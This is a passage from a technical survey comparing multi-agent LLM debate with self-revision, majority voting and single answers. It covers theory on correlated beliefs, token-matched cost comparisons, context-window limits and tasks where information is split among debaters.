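| Satisfiability problems | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, open-ended | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

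Satisfiability problems are hard to solve but easy to check, because a model only has to substitute its values into each condition. All five models improved on them, and revision made a correct answer wrong on at most 2.1% of the problems. Within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, revision also tended to help more on tasks whose answers are easier to verify. These results fit Huang's explanation, since self-criticism works when the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

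DeepSeek's gain on Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive than it looks. It first answered 13.5% of the questions correctly. In revision it lost 8.5 points by changing right answers to wrong ones and gained 15 by correcting wrong ones, which brought its score to 20%. If the questions had about five options each, guessing would also score around 20%, so a model that began below that level could improve just by changing its answers at random. Claude Haiku also changed its answers often on a version of Codenames, where it replaced its clue on about 99% of turns and its score went down.

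Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a vote that used the same computation, so extra computation may explain part of the benefit. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports gains from self-correction without outside help, though the gains were steadier when models could consult external sources.

### What changes when all the voices share a text

When one model writes several speakers, their opinions are not independent, because each speaker's words depend on what the earlier speakers said. Suppose each of three speakers has a 0.6 chance of being right. If they answer independently, the majority is right 65% of the time. If the second and third always agree with the first, the majority is right 60% of the time, no more often than one speaker alone.

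Using separate copies doesn't solve this if the copies read the same text. Xu and colleagues prove that one model playing every role produces the same distribution of discussions as separate copies of it, as long as each role has the same instructions and sees the same history. A copy has no private memory that would make it answer differently. They also had one model play all the parts, in a single conversation, of automatically designed workflows for several copies. Across six tests, its scores stayed within four points of the originals, often at a lower estimated cost because the computer could reuse its processing of the earlier text. The proof doesn't apply to the first answers in Du's procedure, because the copies give those before seeing one another's work.

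A shared text might also make mistakes harder to notice. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "self-correction blind spot", in which models miss errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they appear to come from outside. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) gives the average rate as 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models. The blind spot resembles Mercier and Sperber's finding that people criticise other people's claims better than their own. It isn't total, however. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that even models without reasoning training can recover, within one text, from errors that researchers insert into their reasoning.

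Song tested whether a model reviews its own work better in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then reviewed them after five errors had been deliberately added to each. Song scored the reviews with F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms and reaches 100% for a perfect review. A review in a new conversation that contained only the finished work scored 28.6%. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse. However, Song left out one run whose records couldn't be verified, and including it would have made that difference significant. A second review in the original conversation, with the first one still visible, scored 21.7%.

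## Debate compared with a plain vote

Debaters who have read one another's answers are no longer independent, so debate is worthwhile only if the reading improves their answers enough to make up for the lost independence. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this by comparing a vote taken before the debaters read one another's answers with a vote taken at the end. The early vote was more accurate on average. The paper also offers a mathematical explanation, in which debate leaves each debater's chance of being right unchanged on average.

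### Voting before and after the debate

The main debates followed Du's procedure with five copies of either Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, and ran for two, three or five rounds. Unlike Du and colleagues, Choi and colleagues don't count the initial answers as a round, so a two-round debate produces 15 answers. The plain vote used only the five initial answers.

The seven tests were 100 sums, 300 GSM8K problems, the professional medicine and formal logic parts of MMLU (272 and 126 questions), and 300 questions each from CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and HH-RLHF. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage, and HH-RLHF tests whether it can pick which of two chatbot responses people judged more helpful or less harmful. The table shows two-round debates in which every copy read every other copy's responses.

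| Test (% correct) | Qwen: one answer | Qwen: debate | Qwen: vote | Llama: one answer | Llama: debate | Llama: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
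| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

The vote led debate by about three points on average for both models, but with Qwen, that lead came entirely from the two mathematics tests. Debate did slightly better on four of the other five, and without arithmetic, debate averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. The vote's lead is more solid with Llama, where it won on five of the seven tests and stays 2.5 points ahead without arithmetic.

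Longer debates did worse. Qwen's average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five, and Llama's fell from 69.3% to 67.6%. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also reports that extra rounds brought little benefit, while extra debaters generally helped. The two-round averages barely changed when each copy read only some of the others' answers. When a central copy combined the answers, the averages dropped to 65.5% for Qwen and 60.9% for Llama, below the scores for a single answer.

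### Larger models, personas and summaries

The vote did about as well as debate in most of the further checks. With Qwen2.5 32B, it scored 94.3% on GSM8K and 86.7% on HellaSwag, compared with 94.0% and 86.3% for a two-round debate. With three copies of GPT-4, the two methods scored within a point of each other on all four tests that Choi and colleagues ran.

They also gave the Qwen 7B copies different personas, such as mathematician, lawyer and doctor. On GSM8K, the vote scored 93.7% and the best debate 89.0%. On professional medicine, debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions.

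Summarising news articles was harder to test because a vote needs answers that match. The researchers instead compared the best copy before debate with the best copy after each round, scoring summaries by how many words they shared with a reference summary. The score was 27.6% before debate and 26.9%, 27.7% and 28.3% after one, two and three rounds. Choi and colleagues think this suggests their findings may extend to open-ended writing, but they used only 30 articles. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that their theory doesn't cover such tasks, because it assumes a fixed list of possible answers and because writing can be better or worse without being right or wrong.

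Some of the advantage that Du and colleagues found for debate may have come from how answers were extracted. Software has to find the final answer in each copy's text, and it can miss a correct answer that appears in an unexpected form. Choi and colleagues therefore told the copies to end with the answer in a fixed format. With this format, Qwen scored 94.0% on GSM8K by voting and 88.7% by debating. With the extraction method from Du's experiments, it scored 67.0% by voting and 75.3% by debating. However, Du and colleagues used a different model, which may have formatted its answers differently.

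### Beliefs as counts

In the theory, each debater keeps a count for each possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count, which is also the probability that it gives the answer. More precisely, the debater draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then uses them to draw an answer, so each answer's chance, averaged over the first draw, equals its share. In each round, the debater adds one to an answer's count each time it reads that answer, including when the answer is its own.

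Suppose five debaters each hold three counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so each has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. On average, three of their five answers will be right. A debater that reads all five then adds an average of three counts to the right answer and two to the wrong one. This gives it an average of six counts out of ten for the right answer, so its average belief is still 0.6.

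The actual number of right answers varies, and the debaters' beliefs move with it:

| Right answers among the first five | Probability | Belief after one round | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 | 94.2% |

If we weight each belief in the third column by its probability, the average is exactly 0.6. The same holds for any starting belief. If a debater has S counts, a share p of them for the right answer, and reads n answers that are each right with probability p, its expected share afterwards is

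(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p.

Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. The standard example is the share of red balls in Pólya's urn. Someone draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls may drift a long way in either direction, but its expected value never changes. In this theory, a debater's belief behaves the same way because the other answers are draws from the belief the debater already holds, so they contain no new information about the question.

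The vote does become less accurate. It is right 68.3% of the time before the debate. Weighting the last column of the table by the probabilities gives 66.7% after one round, and a similar calculation gives 66.2% after two. Each debater is as likely to be right as before, but they have all updated on the same five answers. If most of those answers are wrong, every debater's belief in the correct answer falls, and the next vote is less likely to correct the error.

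*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses this loss as a smaller effective number of voters. With N debaters whose answers have correlation ρ, the effective number is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). In the example, the correlation after one round is 0.05, so five debaters count as about 4.2 voters. With a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 1.7.

In the example, debate doesn't raise the expected individual belief, even though the first answers are independent, because it adds no new information. Correlated errors, to which *Breaking the Martingale Curse* attributes debate's failure to improve beliefs, instead weaken the vote after a debate.

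The theorem concerns each debater's belief, so it doesn't prove that voting first is always better. If the debaters begin with two counts for the right answer and three for the wrong one, a vote is right 31.7% of the time before the debate and 33.3% after one round. A vote amplifies the debaters' leaning, and shared evidence weakens that effect, which helps when they lean towards the wrong answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, therefore slightly overstate the theorem by calling it proof that debate can't beat a vote in expectation.

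Choi and colleagues also prove a minimum success rate for voting when the right answer is the most probable one, but this guarantees little for small groups. With beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4, the main version of the result applies only to more than 50 debaters.

### Does accuracy really stay constant?

To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues measured how often individual debaters were right after each of five rounds, and called the results essentially flat. Qwen's accuracy was flat on four tests. It started and ended at 80.2% on professional medicine, went from 79.0% to 78.7% on HellaSwag, and changed by about a point or less on CommonsenseQA and HH-RLHF. But it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K, and from 54.0% to 49.4% on arithmetic.

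Arithmetic accuracy after the first round is already surprisingly low, since a single copy of Qwen scored 81.4%. Most of the loss apparently happened when the copies first read one another's answers, before these measurements began. On GSM8K, the drop was smaller, from 87.1% for a single answer to 77.4% after one round.

The theory doesn't explain the largest gap in the results, which is on arithmetic, where Qwen scored 99.0% with a vote and 76.0% with debate. In the worked example, a neutral debate lowers the vote's accuracy by only a point or two, but on arithmetic, debate made the individual answers much worse. One possible reason is that Choi and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens and asked for the answer at the end, so a debater that discussed the other solutions at length could be cut off before giving its own. They don't report how often this happened, but Liu and colleagues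 say that truncated responses lowered scores in some of their debates among seven copies of a model.

The results of a more direct check fit the theorem better. For three rounds of debate on formal logic, Choi and colleagues compared each model's estimated belief in the right answer before a round with its expected belief afterwards. The changes ranged from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 2.3. These changes are hard to reconcile with Qwen's nine-point fall on the same test.

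Other experiments also found little benefit from ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues took models trained to solve mathematics problems on their own, ran five copies of each, and compared a vote with one round of debate on four competition-style tests. Moving from the vote to debate changed the average score from 32.8% to 33.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model, from 52.8% to 52.9% for a 4-billion one, and from 54.2% to 53.6% for an 8-billion one.

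Zhu and colleagues ran five-round debates with the same two models that Choi used. For both models, voting scored higher than debate on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and MMLU as a whole. Debate scored higher on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, by 0.4 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama, and slightly higher on formal logic. Llama scored 31.6% on GPQA with debate, compared with 29.0% with voting and 26.6% with a single answer, so debate may have done more there than reduce the harm from voting on hard questions. More generally, Zhu and colleagues found that debate helped more on harder tests, where the first answers also varied more.

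### What counting leaves out

In the theory, each answer adds one count, whether it comes from a careful proof or a lucky guess. Real debaters also read the reasoning behind the answers, and Du and colleagues found that debate lost most of its advantage when copies of the model saw only final answers. If a debater can tell good arguments from bad ones, right answers should influence it more than wrong ones, and its expected belief in the right answer should rise.

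Liu and colleagues add this to the theory as "private critique", in which a debater reads the others' arguments and adds counts of its own based on its judgement of them. Suppose that each debater in the example adds two counts. If it split them in line with its existing belief, 1.2 would go to the right answer and its belief would not change. If better judgement leads it to give the right answer 1.6, its expected total for that answer is 3 + 3 + 1.6 = 7.6 out of 12, and its belief rises from 0.6 to about 0.63. If worse judgement leads it to give the right answer less than 1.2, its belief falls.

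The gains also shrink over time. Each round adds more counts, so the same amount of good judgement makes up a smaller share of the total, while the debaters' answers become more correlated. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why accuracy in their debates usually rose for a few rounds and then declined. The neutral result does not limit every debate among copies, however. After they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to weigh conflicting solutions, one round of debate raised the accuracy of its vote by 4.9 points, whereas before the training it had lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

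Better instructions may improve debate without training. In *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026), debaters write advice aimed at particular claims in another debater's answer. Compared with ordinary debate, this raised the accuracy of individual debaters by an average of 3.62 points, and accuracy after a final vote by 3.52. The paper suggests that specific advice keeps debaters evaluating claims instead of repeatedly following the majority. The method works best when debaters hold different parts of the evidence, and can't be relied on when all of them are wrong.

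Zhu and colleagues note that the theory also simplifies by giving every answer equal weight, whereas a real model may give an answer more weight because of where it appears in the prompt. Weighting by position would probably not favour the correct answer, but weighting by confidence might. They prove that expected belief in the correct answer rises if more confident answers are more often right and debaters give them more weight.

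The theorem also requires each debater's belief to match the average belief of the debaters it reads. This holds for identical copies that all read one another, but it can fail when the debaters differ. Suppose one debater has eight counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one, while another has one for each. Their beliefs in the right answer are 0.8 and 0.5, which average 0.65. If each reads both answers, the first debater's expected belief falls to 0.775 and the second's rises to 0.575. The average rises to 0.675 because the first debater has more counts, so its belief changes less. If the surer debater were mistaken, the average would fall, so differences between debaters help only if the beliefs of those who are right are harder to change.

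Debate may also improve when the first answers vary. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers and started the debate with five that were as different as possible. For Qwen, this raised the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five from 79% to 91%. They prove that this makes debate more successful, but the proof assumes that a debate with more distinct answers is at least as likely to end correctly. That is doubtful if debaters only follow the most common answer, because choosing for variety can discard several copies of the right answer and keep several different mistakes. In their ordinary debates, the correlation between initial variety and improvement was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Debate that started from varied answers beat a plain vote on most tests, including GSM8K for Qwen (92.0% to 90.8%), but did worse than the vote on MMLU for both models.

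### A theorem in favour of debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reach a result more favorable to debate in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, which studies models that evaluate other models' work. In their theory, debaters use one another's responses to infer an underlying concept that determines the right answer, and debate beats a vote under certain conditions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes the two theories as complementary because they make different assumptions.

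Hu finds that the next round will be more accurate if some response strongly fits the right concept than if none does. This is consistent with the counting theory. In the worked example, debaters who read one right answer end the round with a belief of 0.4, while those who read none end it with 0.3. But before the answers were known, the expected belief was still 0.6. Debate needs something more to beat the vote, such as debaters who recognise the good response and follow it even when it is outnumbered.

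### Keeping right answers

Choi and colleagues used the answer key to test how much that ability might help. Once a debater gave the right answer, the software kept it for the rest of the debate, while wrong answers could still change. On formal logic, Qwen's accuracy after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. Across the seven tests, it rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, above the vote's 76.9%.

This is a generous upper limit, because the key also lets a debater keep a right answer that it reached by luck. On a four-option test like formal logic, someone who guessed at random six times and could keep the first right guess would succeed 82% of the time. So part of the improvement may come from having more attempts, and the experiment can't show how much would remain if debaters had to recognise a good argument themselves.

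Choi and colleagues used the majority answer as a guide to the truth in the absence of an answer key. In their *MAD-Conformist* version, a debater keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In *MAD-Follower*, a debater adopts the majority answer with probability 30% and otherwise writes a new one.

| Qwen's average over seven tests (%) | Two rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
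| Ordinary debate | 73.3 | 70.8 |
| MAD-Conformist | 76.3 | 75.2 |
| MAD-Follower | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Plain vote, no debate | 76.9 | 76.9 |

(The averages for ordinary debate differ slightly from those given earlier because the paper reports different formal logic scores in its two sets of results.)

Both changes improved debate, but neither beat the plain vote on average. After five rounds, most of the improvement was on the two mathematics tests, where ordinary debate had hurt accuracy most. On the other five tests, MAD-Follower averaged 69.8%, compared with 69.1% for both ordinary debate and the vote. We would expect roughly this result from rules that protect the majority's answer, since a debate that always returned the first majority answer would match the vote while using more computation.

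## Debate compared with other methods at equal cost

Comparing a debate with a single answer is unfair because the debate makes many more attempts. Choi's two-round debates, for example, did better on average than a single answer but worse than a plain vote.

The single answer that debate is compared with is often weak too. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*) tested five published debate methods, including Du's and Liang's, on nine tests with four models. Each debate used about six model calls per question. With GPT-4o mini, the debates beat a plain answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, much as earlier papers had reported. Most of that advantage disappeared when the single model had to reason step by step. On MMLU, a plain answer scored 65.3%, Du's debate 74.7%, one step-by-step answer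 80.7%, and a vote over step-by-step answers 82.1%. No debate method significantly beat one step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and test. Debate did better at mathematics, where Du's method with GPT-4o mini scored 75.4% on MATH and the vote 74.0%.

### Counting the tokens

Even a vote with the same number of answers costs less than a debate, because debaters also have to read. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent samples that would use the same number of tokens. For K debaters and T rounds, counting the initial answers as the first round, it is

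equivalent samples = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes, the rest being the prompt. The first term counts the answers. The second counts the reading, since in every round after the first, each of the K debaters reads K − 1 answers from the round before.

With three debaters, three rounds and r = 0.5, the debaters write nine answers and read twelve. Each answer they read costs half a sample, so the debate costs as much as 15 samples. On the same assumption, Du's standard debate of three debaters and two rounds costs nine samples. The vote in that experiment used six samples, which matched the debate's number of answers but not its tokens. Reading costs grow quickly with group size, and ten debaters over three rounds would cost as much as 120 samples.

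The formula assumes that debaters see only the latest answers. If the whole conversation stays in the prompt, the three-by-three debate uses as many tokens as 22.5 samples. The formula also counts every token equally, though companies that sell access to models usually charge less for tokens the model reads than for tokens it writes. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, the debate that uses as many tokens as 15 samples costs the same as 11 samples.

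Debate and voting don't have to use exactly the same number of tokens for a comparison to be useful. If a vote does as well as a debate while using no more tokens, the debate has no advantage at that token budget. To show that debate has an advantage, researchers have to show that it beats a vote that used at least as many tokens.

### Nine samples against nine debate answers

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. It tested 23 open models from eleven families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. The experiment compared a three-round debate among three copies of each model, following Du's procedure, with a vote over nine independent answers. Four tasks had 100 questions each, and a fifth was to write biographies of 40 computer scientists.

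| Task (average over 23 models, %) | One answer | Vote of nine | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 64.6 | 55.6 | 51.8 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. It did no better than the vote on the first three tasks and significantly worse on CommonsenseQA. The biography score is the share of checkable claims that a panel of models judged true. Debate raised it by only one point, which gives little support to Du's claim that debate removes false statements. The "vote" on biographies pooled the claims from nine drafts, so its nine-point lead is partly due to the scoring.

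Debate and voting generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the debaters kept rereading a growing transcript. With the same total, the vote could have included about 31 samples, more than three times as many as it did, although the extra answers might not have helped much.

Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. In a separate test with ten teams of three different models each, the score rose from 84.6% for a vote on the initial answers to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% through three more. On CommonsenseQA, the score peaked after the first exchange and then fell. Each exchange adds three answers, so the gain from the first one may come partly from the extra attempts.

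### Personas and mixed teams

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether debate works better when the debaters think differently. They wrote 50 eccentric personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans and a Soviet-era bureaucrat who wants everything in triplicate. For each model, they chose the three personas whose internal representations differed most. Debates with these personas scored 2.7 points lower than ordinary debates on GSM8K and 4.4 points lower on CommonsenseQA.

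Teams with three nearly identical personas did even worse, losing 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. Making the personas more varied recovered some of the loss, so the problem probably isn't that personas as different as a Zen master and a bureaucrat may struggle to build on each other's arguments. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that playing any persona uses up capacity that a small model needs for the question, but they tested only eccentric personas in these teams. An ordinary persona, such as a careful accountant, might lower scores much less.

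Different models are a more natural source of variety, because they have different training and may make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues drew each debater's reply from a randomly chosen model and report that this improved every debate method they tried. However, they compared the mixed debates with the average of the two models' separate results, and a vote over answers from both models might have improved on that average just as much.

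Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting in 80 teams of three different models. Debate averaged 88.4%, while a vote over nine answers, three from each model, averaged 89.4%. The difference was statistically significant and almost the same on a second set of questions. Debate was significantly better only in teams made up entirely of strong models, where it led by 0.4 points. Teams of four models, one of them appearing twice, did about as well by debating as by voting.

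Mixing models helped weak teams. In 19 cases, a team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least ten points after debating. In these cases, the average gain over the best member was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with a vote alone, so the teams didn't need a discussion to benefit from their variety.

### Running out of room

A model's context window is the most text it can read and write in one call. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per answer, so they may fill the window before the debate ends. In Ferreira's first runs, this happened to five models with windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. They returned empty answers, which the scoring software marked as wrong. Debate appeared to trail voting by 1.8 points, but the gap shrank to 0.1 when the researchers repeated the affected runs with windows of 131,000 tokens.

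An incorrect token limit made debate look better than it was on GPQA. Debate initially scored 3.2 points higher than the vote, though the difference was not significant. The researchers then found that their software had limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking instead of 40,960. Many independent answers stopped partway through a derivation, while debaters in later rounds could use one another's work to finish sooner. With the limit corrected, a single answer scored 49.1%, debate 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

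Some of the other results may still contain similar errors. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3.5 9B unexpectedly scored lower with a vote among nine answers (61%) than with a single answer (72%).

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, turn this competition for space into a theory. If a window holds W tokens, the question takes q, fixed instructions take c, and each message takes m, then one of n debaters has

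g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left for thinking. Suppose the window holds 4,000 tokens, the question and instructions take 300, and each message takes 400. A model answering alone has 3,700 tokens to think with, one of five debaters has 2,100, and one of nine has only 500.

The researchers limited the length of a single model's answers to measure how accuracy depends on room to think. Accuracy was near zero when the limit was too short for a solution, rose steeply around the length of a typical solution, and then levelled off. Debate can therefore beat a vote of the same size only if reading the messages raises the model's maximum accuracy enough to make up for having less room to think. Suppose a model's maximum accuracy is 80%, and it has room to reach 95% of its maximum on its own but only 85% as a debater. The messages would then have to raise the maximum by more than nine points for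 debate to do better.

Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size. It was significantly better in 57% and significantly worse in 0.5%. The vote used one answer per debater, while the debaters could also revise their answers. With windows of 1,200 tokens, the vote led by 42 points on average, but this average includes many cases in which the debaters had almost no room to think. The lead fell below one point at 6,000 tokens.

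The theory therefore explains why debate fails when the context window has little room more than why it fails to beat other methods when there is plenty. Nguyen and colleagues tested the second question more directly. They held thinking room fixed, measured whether reading other answers raised a model's accuracy ceiling, and found small effects in both directions. Even a large window can run short of room. In Ferreira's GPQA debates, three reasoning models with 40,000-token limits could nearly fill a 131,000-token window by the third round.

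### Equal thinking tokens

Debate can also be compared with one longer answer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both methods the same limit on thinking tokens. Prompts and final answers didn't count toward the limit, so debaters could read one another's work without using up their tokens. The questions, from FRAMES and MuSiQue, required a model to chain several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born.

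In the debate, two copies of the model answered separately and criticised each other, and another call produced the final answer. The "several answers" method split the allowance among independent answers and had a judge choose one. The table shows averages over both sets for Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One answer (%) | One answer, told to analyse more (%) | Debate (%) | Several answers and a judge (%) |
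|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

On average, debate beat a single answer only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning with either method. Most of that lead came from the two Gemini models. With more tokens, the single answer led by at most three points.

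Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, scoring higher on MuSiQue with debate than with a plain single answer at every token allowance (47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000 tokens). Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's single answers used much less than the allowance, while methods with several calls produced more thinking in total, which probably explains the difference. When they told the single model to analyse the question at greater length, its score rose to 45.5%, which removed most of debate's lead.

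### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine studies, including Choi's, Zhang's, and Tran and Kiela's. The results cover 516 set-ups in which several model instances communicate, though not all are debates. On average, these set-ups scored 5.1 points below methods that combined independent samples and 1.2 points below methods with a matched limit on some resource, such as thinking tokens. Communication beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but lost its advantage in 53 of them when repeated sampling replaced the single answer.

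In eight studies, debate did worse on average than these stronger baselines. The exception, by Wunderlich and colleagues, showed a two-point gain, but it contributed only two set-ups and matched computation only roughly. Nguyen and colleagues note that it also gave each debater a separate context window, so reading didn't reduce the space left for reasoning.

The audit is weak evidence of how often communication helps in general, because six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical checks of claims about multi-agent systems, and Zhang's alone supplies 180 of the 516 set-ups. The finding that communication helps less often against a vote than against a single answer is more reliable, because it compares the same systems with both baselines. All five studies that reported both comparisons showed this drop.

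Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds. Debate scored 56.7% using an average of 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% using 13,982. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and the results are still consistent with an advantage for debate of up to 3.5 points.

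A placebo version that replaced each message with one about a different question scored 55.0%, so the content of the messages added little, if anything. But debate made the copies more confident in their mistakes. All five agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Expected calibration error was 0.271 for debate and 0.079 for the independent answers.

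### Can a message add information?

Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason to expect a single model to do at least as well as several communicating copies. The argument has three steps:

1. A single model can see the full context, meaning the question and any material that comes with it. The copies' messages are made from that same context, perhaps with some randomness.
2. Processing something can't add information about the answer that wasn't there already. This is the data processing inequality. In symbols, if Y is the answer, C the context and M the messages, then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
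3. The best possible guesser who sees the context therefore does at least as well as the best possible guesser who sees only the messages. The first guesser could always write the same messages and then follow the second guesser's rule.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to ideal guessers, and a real model doesn't extract everything its context contains. For example, the number 8,051 determines its two prime factors, so the hint "try 83" adds no information in this sense. The hint would still save a struggling model a lot of work, since 8,051 = 83 × 97. The argument would also count against step-by-step reasoning, which clearly helps even though the model generates it from the question too.

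Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for debaters who all have the same evidence, and acknowledges this limit. A real model can improve with more computation, and communicating is one way to use it. So theory can't settle whether debate or voting uses computation better, and we have to rely on experiments like those above.

The argument also allows for a model that uses its context badly. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text that Qwen3-30B received. They compared a single answer with a chain of calls in which each call handled one step and passed on its result. The single answer was better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the chain was clearly better at 70%. The chain also did better when they masked 70% of the tokens, but not when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences. This suggests that dividing up the work can help when a text is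 badly corrupted, but they didn't test debate this way.

### Debaters who hold different facts

Messages can add information when each debater knows something the others don't. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 tasks with this setup in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, based on a classic social psychology experiment. In one, four debaters must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City is across a bridge, that East Town is through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks like a poor choice.

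Each debater also has one private fact. The river is just below the bridge, a dam is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the group should take the driveway to North Hill. Nobody tells the debaters that their information differs.

Across 15 models, groups of models chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single model that had all the facts. Discussion helped somewhat. On three of the tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% before discussion to 23.3% afterwards, but it was 73.3% with all the facts. The accuracy of groups of people rose from 12.5% to 38.5%. Li and colleagues found that the models could use a private fact once a group member mentioned it, but that they settled on what everyone already knew and rarely asked what others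 might know. A more structured way of communicating improved the results substantially.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's split-evidence test gave an even worse result. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. The evidence all five saw favoured the wrong candidate, while the evidence divided among them favoured the right one.

| Method | Correct (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
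| One answer with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |
| Debate | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| Vote of five, each seeing part of the evidence | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Vote of thirty, each seeing part of the evidence | 1.0 | 23,002 |

Debate beat both votes, including the one that used about as many tokens. A larger vote did worse because each copy tended to choose the wrong candidate, and voting amplified that tendency. But debate also did worse than random guessing (25%) and than a debate with irrelevant messages.

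All five debaters mentioned all their private evidence on only 6% of the questions. They also reinforced one another's mistakes. When all five had chosen the wrong candidate that the shared evidence favoured, a debater abandoned it 4.4% of the time after reading the others' real messages, compared with 63.0% after reading irrelevant ones. When one model can read all the evidence, giving it everything is more accurate and uses far less compute than splitting the evidence among several models and having them discuss it.

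## Answers changed during debate, for better and for worse

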